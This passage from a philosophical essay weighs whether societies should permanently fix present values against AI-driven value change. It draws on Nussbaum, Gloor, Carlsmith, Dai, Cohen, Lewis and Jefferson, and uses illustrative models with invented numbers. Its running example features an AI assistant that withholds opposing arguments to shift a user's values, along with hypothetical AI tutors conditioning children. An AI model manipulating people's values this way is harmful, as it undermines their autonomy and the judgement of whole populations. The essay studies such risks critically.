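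Witnesses are useful only if the same influence has not reached them. Such witnesses are easy to find for one recruit or one addict, but they would be much harder to find if most of a country had spent years talking with the same AI assistant. The country would then have to rely on older records, foreigners, or people who had avoided the assistant.

### Warning signs and degrees

These tests cannot sharply separate endorsed change from corruption. If we set the standard high, nearly everyone fails. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, worries about political theories that demand more self-knowledge and reflective self-endorsement than most citizens have. But a standard low enough for ordinary people with ordinary upbringings to pass may also let the contented recruit pass.

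The tests can supply warning signs, most of which an outsider could check without relying on the possibly corrupted judgement of the person who changed. It is a warning sign if she could not leave or slow the process down, if the source held back opposing arguments, if whoever chose the method stood to gain from the change, or if the process broke a rule about persuasion that she had written down beforehand. Another is that she can no longer explain her old value well enough that people who hold it would recognise it. The recruit's case shows nearly all these signs, and the convert's shows none. The parent's and the pupil's cases show the first sign, since the parent could not turn back and the pupil could not leave. Anna's assistant withheld arguments, and if the beef producers' association paid for the assistant, that is a second sign.

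This affects two premises of the closing-window argument. Even if people don't notice that their values have been corrupted, logs and outsiders can reveal signs of corruption while both remain available. To show that most of the change AI causes will be corruption, supporters of the argument would have to say how many warning signs are enough, then count cases like Anna's, on which reasonable tests disagree.

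Warning signs can also appear when a change is legitimate. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann asks that AI systems neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. A guardian that treated every warning sign as proof would have kept the pupil out of school and talked the parent out of having a child. A milder response is to supply whatever the process left out. Anna could spend the next few months hearing the best case for caring about cattle from people who believe it. If her concern returns, the selection of arguments probably caused much of the original change. If it does not, she has better reason to think the change is her own, but not proof, because the first year may have affected how she hears the new arguments.

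## The objection that present values are already manipulated

If a year of one-sided argument makes Anna's new indifference to cattle suspect, her old concern may be suspect too. Suppose it began when she was fourteen and an animal charity showed a film at her school. The charity chose its most harrowing footage and left out the well-run farms. A girl everyone admired gave up meat that week, and Anna copied her. The charity withheld opposing arguments and stood to gain donations, just as the beef producers' association would withhold arguments and stand to gain sales if it paid for her assistant. If Anna now commits to her concern for cattle, she may only be protecting the work of whoever influenced her first.

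Opponents of early commitment can apply the same doubt to whole societies:

1. People should protect present values from AI influence only if those values deserve protection.
2. Advertising, schooling, status competition, propaganda, recommender systems and natural selection produced present values, and these forces often spread values for reasons unrelated to their merit.
3. So present values may not deserve protection, and fixing them would make earlier manipulation permanent.

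This objection has three versions. The universal version is that nobody's values have ever been free of manipulation. The distortion version is that present values are worse than those people held before or could reach later. The dating version is that any baseline is arbitrary, because there is no good reason to fix the values of 2026 rather than those of 2000, before social media, or of 1900, before broadcast advertising. Developers who penalize an AI system for changing its users' preferences also have to choose a baseline.

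The universal version is almost certainly true. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research on how preferences form. People's core values partly reflect how secure their early lives were. People often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. They also express different preferences depending on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. An assembly that tried to record a nation's values before committing to them would therefore partly create those values by asking about them.

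### Wanting only what one can get

In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour and stops wanting them. In *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter first published in 1983, Jon Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive. People adjust what they want to what they can get, without choosing to. Elster asks why a society should judge its arrangements by people's wants when those arrangements may have shaped the wants. A utilitarian who counted only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes. He adds that if preferences adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so they could not help anyone choose between policies.

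In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2012) describes severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not consider themselves malnourished. Afterwards, they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum also cites a 1944 survey near Calcutta, the year after a great famine, in which 45.6% of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows tend to be especially deprived of food and health care. Making the villagers' preferences permanent before the programme arrived might have preserved the women's acceptance of dirty water.

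These cases do not all involve distorted values. The villagers lacked information, and they probably cared about their children's health all along. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence of values, but AI systems should not be aligned to preferences directly. A supporter of early commitment could therefore protect the villagers' concern for health without protecting their acceptance of the water.

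An uncorrupted value is harder to find in the case of Jayamma, a labourer whom Nussbaum also describes. Jayamma knew that the brick kiln where she worked paid women less than men for heavier work, but she did not see this as wrong. An AI system that learned from her behaviour might infer that unequal pay suited her. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) warns that systems which follow adaptive preferences could act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination.

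Adaptation is not always bad, however. Nussbaum points out that children who want to fly like birds eventually drop the wish and are probably better off. To explain why it is worse to stop wanting equal pay than to stop wanting to fly, we need an account of what people have a right to, which the fable doesn't provide. Adaptation also differs from manipulation because it can happen without anyone planning it. John Stuart Mill's account of women's upbringing, which Nussbaum discusses, describes something closer to manipulation. Mill argued that men wanted women to obey willingly and used education to bring this about.

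Calling people's values distorted also carries risks. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) describes the worry that dismissing people's strongly held preferences as adaptive casts doubt on their rationality. A government could make this claim to justify reshaping its citizens' values. Opponents of early commitment therefore need to explain who may correct distorted values, and how.

### Values and natural selection

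Natural selection shaped human values, and evolutionary debunking arguments hold that this gives people reason to doubt at least some of them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, give an example. Suppose someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that she took a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief might still be true, but she no longer has good reason to hold it. Similarly, if people hold certain values because those values helped their ancestors reproduce, holding them is not evidence that they are correct.

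Local debunking arguments target particular values. Dale and Saad cite one against the desire for retribution and another against favouring one's own species. The second traces this favouritism to tribalism, which gives Anna's father a reason to doubt his view that cattle hardly matter. Global arguments target a whole domain, such as morality. The conclusion of the most ambitious one Dale and Saad consider is that all our values are deeply mistaken and we cannot correct them. They argue that even if this argument is unsound, an engineer whose evidence misleadingly supports it should not simply build her own values into an AI system.

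How much this matters for early commitment depends on how large the error is. Dale and Saad contrast moral beliefs that are slightly off because people's concepts are crude with beliefs that are wrong in ways of immense moral significance. A society might still do tolerably well if it permanently fixed slightly crude values, but not if it fixed its indifference to most of the creatures that can suffer. Anti-realists can avoid part of this worry because they do not expect values to match an independent truth, but Dale and Saad note that learning where a value came from could still lead people to reject it on reflection.

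### A history that fits every value

A supporter of committing early can reply that all values have causes, so having causes does not discredit any particular one. Anna's concern for cattle has causes, but so do her father's indifference and the objector's dislike of manipulation. An objector who refused to protect values because they had causes would have to give up that dislike too, and with it the reason for objecting. The values people might reach by waiting will also have causes, so the objection, when applied to all values, does not favour waiting over committing.

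This reply does not show that present values are sound. If a factory stamped random numbers on its thermometers, people would have reason to distrust every thermometer it made. Dale and Saad suggest that when an argument threatens many of people's beliefs, rejecting the argument may be more reasonable than overhauling the beliefs. That justifies continuing to use present values, but using a value requires less confidence than making it permanent. Anna can reasonably order the curry tonight because of a concern that began with a film, but a permanent ban on beef would need much stronger support. The reply therefore defends personal resolutions and other commitments that people can easily undo.

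### Comparison without a pure starting point

We can compare two influences on Anna without finding a version of her that nobody influenced, just as doctors can tell that a patient has got worse without having met anyone in perfect health. After seeing the film, Anna spent years arguing with her father and reading what farmers said in reply. Her assistant gave her only one side for a year. Her old concern has therefore withstood more criticism than her new indifference, even though both began with selective evidence.

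Nussbaum's cases suggest also asking whether people who have lived both ways want to go back. Women who learn to read do not want to become illiterate again, and she thinks none of her stories of women gaining such capabilities could plausibly happen in reverse. Elster similarly says that changes resulting from learning are likely to be irreversible, whereas someone with adaptive preferences may prefer the city while living there and the country after moving there.

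But the recruit in the meditation group does not want to go back either. Nussbaum therefore gives most weight to judgments people make when they are well informed and not intimidated, and she relies mainly on an independently defended list of human goods. She also denies that desires are "adaptive through and through", because nobody can argue a hungry person into believing she isn't hungry. If AI systems could reshape even people's most basic desires, their unwillingness to go back would be much weaker evidence.

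A simple model shows why an early commitment does not need a pure starting point. Suppose that each year a share *a* of people's sound values becomes distorted, while people correct a share *r* of their distorted ones. If these rates stay constant, the distorted share eventually settles at:

long-run distorted share = a / (a + r)

The table assumes that 40% of present values are distorted.

| Situation | Newly distorted each year (*a*) | Corrected each year (*r*) | Distorted after 20 years | Distorted in the long run |
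|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present values fixed permanently | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Values open, weak AI influence | 1% | 3% | 32% | 25% |
| Values open, strong AI influence | 6% | 3% | 63% | 67% |
| Values open, strong AI influence that also hinders correction | 6% | 1% | 75% | 86% |

In an example with invented numbers, locking in present values is better than leaving them open to strong AI influence if 40% of them are distorted, but slightly worse in the long run if 70% are distorted and the AI influence doesn't hinder correction. Anyone making the distortion version of the objection therefore has to show how distorted present values are, not just that they are distorted. But nobody knows how to count distorted values or how much each one matters.

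Comparison only partly answers the dating version. A legislature can set the voting age at 18 without proving that 17 would be wrong because little depends on the difference, but much more depends on when a society fixes its values. If Americans had permanently fixed their country's values in 1850, they would probably have preserved slavery. Supporters can reply that people living now can only act now, which explains the timing of a commitment but doesn't show that present values are good. Comparison therefore supports entrenching values that have withstood long criticism, such as opposition to slavery, and leaving the rest open.

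### Whether AI influence is different

Supporters may accept that parents, teachers and advertisers shaped present values, but argue that AI influence will be stronger, more precise and controlled by fewer people. Older influences often worked against one another. Anna heard from the charity at school, saw the butcher's advertisements on her way home and listened to her father at dinner. AI systems could learn what works on her in particular, and a few companies might control the systems that talk to nearly everyone.

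The evidence for these differences is mixed. The persuasion experiments found large effects, but these mostly faded and depended little on personal information. Concentrated control is plausible if most people use the same few assistants, but it would not be new. Governments have run schools and broadcasters, and if Mill was right, men used education to shape women's values.

Recommender systems also make it difficult to separate present values from AI influence. For years they have selected much of what people watch, and flattering AI assistants may since have strengthened some of the resulting convictions. So the more damage supporters of early commitment think AI systems have already done, the less reason they have to trust the values they want to commit to. This strengthens the distortion version of the objection but doesn't prove it, because education and contact with other ways of life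 have also removed some older distortions, as the programme in Andhra Pradesh did. Nobody has measured the overall effect.

If AI influence is more dangerous than older influences, people have reason to hold their values steady until they can defend themselves against it. This supports only a temporary commitment, with a date or condition for ending it.

### Protecting revision instead of its results

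A society could also commit to protecting the ways people revise their values. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose argument Nussbaum summarises, points out that laws help create people's preferences and so cannot be justified simply by appealing to them. He concludes that a constitution should protect free deliberation. Kanwal and Tran reason similarly about AI. Since any design will influence what people come to want, they propose governing how AI systems affect the way people's values develop, rather than matching the systems to preferences at one moment. They want changes in values to be coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in evidence and protected from manipulation. Tests of endorsement could help people judge whether a change meets these conditions.

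Dale and Saad recommend a related rule for AI systems that encounter debunking arguments. The systems should err towards changing their values too little, and people should be able to correct them. A mistaken change could make almost any powerful AI system dangerous, whereas people can later fix a system that failed to make a good change. They compare civilization to a child who must not adopt goals that would destroy her future but can make lesser mistakes as long as she eventually overcomes them.

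In the model, protecting revision means reducing the rate of new distortion without reducing the rate of correction. If 40% of values are distorted now and people correct 3% of distorted values a year, new distortion must stay below 2% a year for open revision to do better in the long run than committing to present values. If the protection is too weak to keep it below that rate, there is still a case for committing.

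A process for revising values also has a history and contains values. Nussbaum argues that any acceptable procedure would contain so many moral values that it would amount to taking a position on what is good. Someone who thinks that people should obey religious authorities without question, for example, will not accept a process that protects dissent. Dale and Saad note that under the most ambitious debunking argument, even our choice of a criterion for finding the right values is suspect. Protecting revision cannot answer that argument, and it fixes some values, such as openness to criticism and freedom from intimidation. But it fixes fewer values than a commitment to everything people now care about, and people can use those same values to criticise the process. This supports binding rules that protect revision, but not rules that fix its present results.

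Nussbaum describes Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted giving up the veil. When a political group asked her to support making veiling compulsory, she strongly opposed the proposal. She could keep her own values without wanting the law to decide for other women. Anna could similarly keep refusing beef and campaign for a ban that later voters could repeal. She would have reason to make a different rule hard to repeal, one that prevented either the charity or the beef producers' association from controlling which arguments those voters heard.

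## Whether moral anti-realism supports committing early

Much of the case against early commitment rests on the fear that present values are mistaken. A moral anti-realist can object that there is no moral truth for them to be mistaken about. If that is right, people may seem to gain little by waiting and lose little by making their present values permanent.

### The anti-realist case for committing

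On this view, the values Anna will hold in twenty years cannot be more correct than those she holds now. When she asks whether a change in her values would be a loss, she has only her present values to judge by. By those values, a future in which she has stopped caring about cattle is worse, because one fewer person will be looking out for them. So she should do what she can now to make sure she keeps caring about them.

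Moral anti-realism gives less support to committing early than it seems to. If there is no moral truth, neither Anna's present values nor her later ones can be more correct. The argument depends on the claim that she must judge by what she cares about now. That is true, but it applies to realists too, and whether it supports committing early depends on what she cares about. If she cares only about cattle, she should protect that concern. If she also wants to understand what she is doing and why, she may want to hear arguments that could change her mind.

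Anna can be wrong about her own values even if anti-realism is true. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last essay in a nine-part series defending anti-realism, Lukas Gloor lists the belief that anti-realism rules out such mistakes among the bad reasons for settling one's values early.

### Gloor on forming convictions

Gloor says Anna makes this kind of error if her present view differs from her idealized values, the ones she would hold after ideal reflection. To make this more definite, he imagines a reflection procedure, which consists of an environment to think in and a strategy for using it. In his favourite environment, Anna might live in a comfortable house by a lake with a superintelligent AI adviser that tries to stay neutral. She could talk with simulated philosophers, or run copies of her younger self to see what she would have valued if she had read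 the same books in a different order. At the end, she would give the adviser a precise statement of her values.

Reflection strategies range from open-minded to conservative. Someone with an open-minded strategy tries to learn as much as possible without favouring any view, while someone with a conservative one starts with convictions, which Gloor defines as opinions that a person guards against drift. At the conservative extreme, she has made up her mind about everything and no longer needs to reflect. But even the most open-minded person has to become more conservative eventually, or her reflection will never produce an answer.

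If moral realism were true, the right time for someone to form a conviction would be when she could see the correct answer. For an anti-realist, the right time depends on whether her idealized values are already there to discover. They are if she would reach the same conclusions however she reflected. Gloor thinks this is only partly true, and that people have to create their values more than many realise. He compares doing good to being athletically fit. A marathon runner and a sprinter can both be fit while training for quite different bodies, and neither is making a mistake. He thinks there are likewise several defensible ways to work out what it means to do good impartially, especially on hard questions such as whether it is good to create additional happy people.

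A person's values may therefore be under-defined, meaning that even all the facts about her do not determine a single set of values. Suppose Anna goes through the procedure twice. The first time, she visits a well-run farm early on and concludes that raising cattle for beef is acceptable if they have good lives. The second time, she starts at a slaughterhouse and concludes that raising cattle for beef is never acceptable. If nothing about her makes one run more faithful than the other, there is no fact about which conclusion expresses her real values. Gloor thinks this is a problem if Anna would have reflected differently had she known it could happen, but not in every case.

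He gives two reasons why no moment for forming convictions is right for everyone. First, a person has to make judgements before she can start reflecting. Anna would have to decide whether to reflect alone, which might make her lonely, or with people whose values might influence hers. She would also have to decide whether to enhance her mind, and whether she would still trust the person she became. In the house by the lake, no animals would need rescuing, so she might lose the sense of urgency that made her care about them. If she is qualified to make these judgements before she begins, it is unclear why she should not settle some moral questions too.

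Second, reflection has its own dangers, and her intuitions about familiar moral questions may be more reliable than her ability to design a safe series of virtual experiments. Attackers could simulate her reflection to learn how to influence its outcome. The adviser might be less neutral than its designers intended. She might try a pleasure simulation and forget for centuries why she came. Gloor also imagines a sweet so delicious that people who taste it would give up all their other values for more. They might feel that they had been convinced of a morality centred on the sweet, but an observer would suspect that something had gone wrong.

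Gloor accepts that someone may reasonably form convictions early if they doubt that they could protect themselves from unwanted drift while reflecting, and if their views seem too important to risk. This reason resembles the closing-window argument. Another good reason is that they can't help being convinced and have a solid grasp of the alternatives. One sign of such a grasp is being able to state rival views well enough to pass for a supporter.

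But Gloor thinks both extremes are unwise for the vast majority of people. Decent and intelligent people have often failed to notice moral catastrophes around them, so he expects further moral insights. Anyone who suspects that her picture of the options is incomplete has a good reason to keep reflecting. He also thinks some questions are more ready to be settled than others. A person can decide now how much of her life to devote to helping others, because the decision is urgent and future discoveries are unlikely to make it much easier. Gloor would rather leave questions about the nature of consciousness open. On this approach, Anna might commit to helping any being that can suffer, without yet deciding whether shrimp can.

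A conviction in Gloor's sense is also much weaker than lock-in. In the discussion below the essay, Dai said the only way he could see to keep a moral view against a persuasive future argument was to make himself unable to hear or accept that argument, which he called "a dangerous hack". Gloor replied that a conviction is little more than great confidence that one won't change one's mind. He would not much regret being pressured by friends into liking beetroot, but he would regret losing a moral conviction that way. He would still be willing to give up the conviction through a process he endorsed.

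Gloor writes about what individuals should do with their own values, and his argument does not extend easily to binding a society. It can support Anna's vow never to eat beef, but it does not support an unrepealable ban. An anti-realist who thinks that several moral views are defensible has little basis for imposing hers on people who hold another. Gloor favours compromise with reasonable opponents, much as members of rival parties respect the same elections, and he suspects that realism is more likely than anti-realism to make people fanatical.

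### Carlsmith on idealized values

Someone who wants to wait might hope that reflection will eventually reveal what she really values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a co-author of *Claude's Constitution*, doubts that idealized values can have the authority to settle that question. He examines the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealized version of her would value it. This view works well for simple errors. For example, a man who wants his puppy to be happy would stop caring about its happiness if he knew it was really an unconscious robot.

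Harder cases arise because people's values are tangled and conflicting. If people already had a complete list of values, we could give someone more knowledge and then check that their list had not changed. Because they don't, the idealization has to produce the list. Without an earlier list to compare it with, we have no independent way to tell whether the procedure has clarified the person's values or replaced them.

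Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons the present Carlsmith can't understand, and says it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. It may have seen something precious, or it may have become an alien. He also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who read it would believe afterwards that it had helped her see more clearly, so she needs to know beforehand whether her idealized self should have read it.

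If she chooses the procedure by her own attitudes, she faces the same regress as with the tests of endorsed change, because she would first have to know which of those attitudes to trust. It also doesn't help if a procedure leads her to approve of it, since brainwashing could do that too.

Carlsmith concludes that people can decide how far to trust each procedure, but that no procedure has authority until someone gives it authority. Gloor quotes Carlsmith's claim that "you must actively create yourself, often in the here and now". Some choices are still better than others, and a person has good reason to give weight to a result that nearly all procedures produce. Carlsmith thinks, for example, that hardly any plausible idealized version of him would want to spend its resources on eating bricks or torturing cats.

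This weakens one argument for waiting, because the values Anna would hold after a century by the lake are not automatically her true ones. But it weakens the case for committing at least as much. If her values are still partly unformed, whoever writes a permanent commitment can't simply preserve them. They have to fill the gaps, and no one has yet shown that their choices would be right either. The novel also shows how hard it is to tell corruption from insight without appealing to moral truth.

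### Cohen on keeping what has value

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when people could replace them with something more valuable. If this bias extends to values, it could give Anna a different reason to keep hers, even if the new ones would be better.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the idea with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could have destroyed the statue and used its rare material to make a better one. Cohen would object that *David* matters as the particular thing it is, and not only for the beauty it contains. Cohen also recognises personal value, which comes from someone's relationship to a thing, so a woman may keep her wedding dress even if she could exchange it for a finer one. His third idea is that people should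 accept some things as given instead of trying to control everything.

Cohen came close to applying this to values when he wrote about changing human nature. He would not want genetic engineers to remove all our bad traits, perhaps including envy, because those traits help make us the particular creatures we cherish. Anna might cherish her concern for cattle as part of who she is. But her concern is about cattle, and she would want them to be safe even if she stopped caring. Cohen's bias gives her a reason to keep the attitude only if the attitude itself is valuable or precious to her.

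The bias is also limited. Cohen held that justice always overrides it, so it would not protect Jayamma's acceptance of unequal pay. He wanted his Oxford college, All Souls, to keep its identity, but he did not insist that every detail stay the same. A people could similarly revise many of its values and remain recognisably the same people. Pugh and colleagues add that the personal value someone places on her own traits gives her a reason to object to others changing them by force. That would support protecting Anna from the beef producers' association, but it would not forbid her to change her own mind. It also does not apply in the same way to people who are not yet born, because they have no traits to cherish.

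Another difficulty is that a bias towards whatever exists favours keeping a change once it has happened. If Anna's assistant has already made her indifferent to cattle, the bias now favours her indifference. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that a good account of conservatism should also favour restoring things that people have recently lost. He bases the bias on people's attachment to the things that make up their lives. He argues that losing these things is painful, and that someone who is always ready to exchange what she has for something better may never be content. On his account, a reason to restore something can remain after its destruction and then gradually fade.

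This explains why a grieving community might want to rebuild a church exactly as it was. It is less useful against the corruption that supporters of early commitment fear, because the victims lose their attachment to the value along with the value itself, and so feel no pain at the loss. If they are content, Quigley's reason for conserving even begins to favour keeping their new values.

Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that people who judge actions by their consequences can explain many of Cohen's cases without his bias, by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value. On that account, a value that has shaped a community for centuries might deserve some protection, but one that spread through an app last year would deserve much less. Either way, Cohen's argument supports some reluctance to give up present values, but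 it doesn't support making them permanent, since he allows a large enough improvement to outweigh the bias.

### Anti-realist reasons to keep values open

Most people's present values include a wish to go on learning. Anna wants to be fair to farmers, to know the facts, and not to cling to a view because it flatters her. Gloor thinks his own moral views changed because he responded to arguments that fitted his deeper intuitions, not at random, and he hopes to respond to such arguments again. Freezing Anna's opinions in the name of her present values would frustrate some of those values. An anti-realist can make this objection without appealing to moral truth.

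This argument does not apply to everyone. A zealot who doesn't want to reflect loses nothing by his own standards if he makes his faith permanent. An anti-realist may dislike and resist the result, but she can't say that he has overlooked a moral fact.

Disagreement is a greater obstacle when a whole society is deciding. Anna and her father have different present values, so they could agree to commit to present values and still not know what to write down. They could commit only to what they share, such as a dislike of pointless cruelty, but they would still disagree about which cruelty is pointless. If each of them also has under-defined values, even a perfect survey of their values would leave gaps for the drafters to fill.

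A society's values at a given time may also owe a lot to competition for status. Dai gives the example of filial piety in China, where people competed to show ever greater devotion until they celebrated someone who had cut off a piece of his own flesh to make medicinal broth for a sick parent. He suggests that this kind of escalation feels like moral progress to the people taking part. A society that committed to its values at that point would have preserved one stage of a contest. An anti-realist could not call the result objectively wrong, but many of the people involved might have wanted something different if they had understood what was driving them.

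Finally, an irreversible choice gives up options that people may later want for reasons they already accept. Anna might learn that some animal she has never considered can suffer, or that cattle would fare worse under a badly written ban. She can value being able to respond without accepting moral realism. As in the model of waiting, though, her options are worth keeping only if the risk of corruption is low enough. Her choice also affects people not yet born, which raises the separate question of what she owes them.

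### What a realist stands to lose

On a realist view, a permanent commitment could preserve an error about something that matters regardless of what anyone thinks. If cattle have strong moral claims and a society permanently commits to ignoring them, it wrongs them for as long as the commitment lasts. A realist cannot take comfort in the idea that no later values could be more correct.

But a realist also has more to fear from corruption than an anti-realist who cares mainly about keeping her present values. Realism supports waiting only while people remain able to look for the moral truth. A population that has learned to treat popularity as proof, or to distrust anyone who disagrees, may never discover its mistakes. So realism gives people a reason to protect their ability to reason even when they are unsure of their conclusions.

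Someone who leans towards anti-realism might still act as though realism were true, in case there is a moral truth to find. Gloor calls this wagering on moral realism, and thinks it makes sense for people who have no firm moral convictions, since they lose little by reflecting further. But a person who already has convictions would risk losing them. He argues that this loss would be as serious as missing the moral truth, because both matter to her as ways of doing good that she finds worth organising her life around.

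This reasoning depends on the version of realism Gloor discusses, in which moral truth consists of whatever would lead sophisticated reasoners to agree. Anna's conviction then counts as true only if others would come to share it, and her reasons for holding it are the same either way. A realist who thinks that even ideal reasoners could all be wrong would not accept that the two losses are equal.

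### Dai on metaethical uncertainty

Dai thinks nobody should be confident enough about metaethics, the study of whether moral truths exist and what they would be, to let a permanent decision depend on it. *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* compares the subject to cryptography. When Dai was an intern at a software company, his boss asked him to break a random number generator that someone in another department had invented. The inventor had rejected the usual advice to use an established method that experts had already tried hard to break. Amateurs often can't see the flaws in their own designs, and Dai thinks philosophers and AI researchers have much the same problem with their theories of morality.

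He warns against building something highly consequential on a theory that has not survived extensive review, though he doesn't object to people inventing new theories. By that standard, it would be a serious mistake to permanently fix a society's values on the grounds that there is no moral truth to discover, even if anti-realism turned out to be correct.

The comparison with cryptography is imperfect because a programmer who gives up her own cipher can use a well-tested one, but no theory of metaethics has comparable support. Gloor argues that people need some framework before they can reflect at all, so they have no neutral default. He also prefers to call morality under-defined rather than unsolved. Dai could answer that people can think within a framework and still be able to abandon it later.

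Dai's uncertainty counts against early commitment, but it also counts against letting values change without any safeguards on the grounds that people can't be wrong about what they value. That would stake a great deal on anti-realism too. Dai (2019) holds in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* that a good long-term future depends on answering hard philosophical questions correctly. Either a hasty commitment or widespread corruption of values could prevent that.

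### How much depends on metaethics

A rough calculation shows how far a view about moral truth should affect Anna's decision. Suppose she is considering whether to make her concern for cattle permanent. If realism is true, she thinks there is a 20% chance that staying open would lead her to a better view. If anti-realism is true, she puts the chance of reaching a view that she would now welcome at 10%. Suppose also that missing such an improvement would be as bad as losing her concern to manipulation. If *p* is the probability she gives to realism, she should stay open as long as the risk of corruption is below:

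0.2p + 0.1(1 − p)

A convinced anti-realist should therefore accept a risk of up to 10%, a convinced realist up to 20%, and someone who is evenly divided up to 15%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that metaethics changes the point at which committing becomes worthwhile without settling whether to commit. If estimates of the risk range from 2% to 50%, disagreement about corruption matters much more than disagreement about moral truth.

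The direction of the effect isn't fixed either. A realist might think corruption would be twice as bad as a missed improvement because it would end the search for truth. The realist's limit would then fall to 10%, the same as the anti-realist's. And if Anna were certain that no reflection could improve her view of cattle, her limit would be zero, and she should commit at any risk of corruption, however small. A realist with the same certainty would make the same choice, so anti-realism would not be the reason for hers.

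## Early commitment as manipulation of future generations

No matter how certain Anna is about cattle, a permanent law would also bind people born after her death, who never had a chance to argue with her. Opponents of early commitment argue that people who fix values to prevent manipulation end up manipulating later generations themselves, because they decide what those generations will value by means that those generations neither chose nor can contest.

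Suppose Anna's generation trains the country's AI tutors to make every child care about cattle, and the tutors succeed. The children grow up content with this concern and see no reason to question it. Supporters of the closing-window argument call that kind of contentment corruption when the beef producers' association causes it, so they need to explain why it is harmless when they cause it themselves.

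### One generation's power over the next

The writer C. S. Lewis raised a similar worry in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He thought humanity's so-called power over nature is really some people's power over others, including people not yet born. Each generation shapes its successors and resists its predecessors. But if one generation learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone born later would be weaker, however good their machines, because that generation would have decided how the machines would be used. Even within that generation, only a small minority would hold the power.

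Some invented numbers illustrate his fear. If each generation keeps 80% of the values it inherits and replaces the rest, about 11% of the original values survive after ten generations. If AI systems raise the share kept to 99.9%, about 99% survive, and each generation can change only one value in a thousand.

Lewis thought past attempts to mould children had mostly failed, and he was glad. Thomas Elyot wanted boys to see no men before age seven, and John Locke wanted children to wear leaky shoes. Obstinate mothers, nurses and children ignored such plans. Lewis expected a powerful state with a real science of conditioning to overcome their obstinacy.

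He did not object to handing values on. Traditional teachers were bound by the moral norms they taught, which he called the Tao, so their work was like "old birds teaching young birds to fly". His future Conditioners would stand outside those norms and choose which conscience to produce. No idea of goodness could guide them, because they would be deciding which idea of goodness people should have, so they would follow whatever impulses they happened to feel.

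Anna can reply that she is one of the old birds, since she lives by the concern she wants to pass on. That answers Lewis's worry about the Conditioners' motives, but not about their power. He also thought that a moral tradition could improve from within. In a passage quoted in LitCharts' *The Abolition of Man*, he calls the step from the Confucian rule of not treating others as you would not want to be treated to the Christian rule of treating them as you would want to be treated a real advance, because anyone who accepted the old rule would recognise the new one as an extension of it. A society that had permanently fixed the old rule, and had AI systems to block departures from it, might never have taken that step.

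### Jefferson and Madison

In the 1789 letter *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson asks whether one generation has the right to bind another. He starts from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces without owning it outright. He argues that the dead have no rights over the earth, so they cannot oblige the living to pay their debts or obey their constitutions.

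Jefferson imagines that the French under Louis XV borrow money from Genoa and spend it on food and drink. They agree to pay nothing for 19 years and then interest of 12⅝% a year forever, which is roughly what a 5% rate would come to if the unpaid interest compounded. Jefferson thinks the next generation would owe the lenders nothing.

Jefferson took the figure of 19 years from mortality tables. In a society where the same number of people are born every year and die at the ages the tables gave, half of the adults alive at any moment will be dead in 18 years and 8 months. After that, most of the people who could have agreed to a law are gone. He concluded that every law and constitution expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force, and not of right". The term would be longer today. If births were steady and everyone lived to exactly 81, half of those over 21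 would be dead in 30 years.

Jefferson did not think the power to repeal laws made the living as free as they would be if laws expired. He argued that a majority that wants to repeal a law often cannot, because factions capture legislatures, bribes corrupt them and representation is unequal.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, written in 1790, Madison doubted that Jefferson's rule would work. He argued that a government that had to renew itself so often would lose the respect that age gives institutions, encourage factions and risk a period without government. Property would lose value as each deadline approached. The obstacles that make repeal difficult would make renewal difficult too, so good laws might lapse by accident.

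Madison also disputed the principle. He argued that the living have a claim to the earth in its natural state, but the dead have improved it, and those who enjoy the improvements owe something in return. Some debts, such as those taken on to repel an invasion, benefit later generations as well as the living. Others may mainly benefit later generations, and he thought the United States' debt at the time was perhaps one of these. He thought obligations could pass down as long as they did not exceed the benefits that came with them.

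A generation that protected its successors from AI manipulation could claim the same kind of credit. It could fairly ask them to help maintain the defences, but it would be harder to justify asking them to adopt its views on unrelated questions, such as eating beef, in return.

Madison added that people tacitly assent to laws they do not oppose. He argued that without some such assumption, majority rule could not bind anyone born into a society. But silence signals assent only if people can object. If AI tutors have trained children never to doubt a value, the children's silence is mainly evidence that the training worked.

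AI also weakens a limit on the power of the dead that Jefferson took for granted. In an 1824 letter to John Cartwright, he wrote that rights and powers belong only to persons, and that the dead are mere matter without a will. An institution of the kind Forethought describes would give dead founders something close to a will, because its AI systems could go on interpreting and enforcing the founders' wishes after the last person who shared them had died.

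### Designed people and open futures

In *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species* (2003), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas considers parents who choose their child's genes. If they select for musical talent, they attach an expectation to it that their daughter cannot respond to. Pugh (2015) explains in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* that Habermas thinks ordinary upbringing differs because children can respond to their parents' reasons. If a mother insists on violin lessons, for example, her daughter can argue with her.

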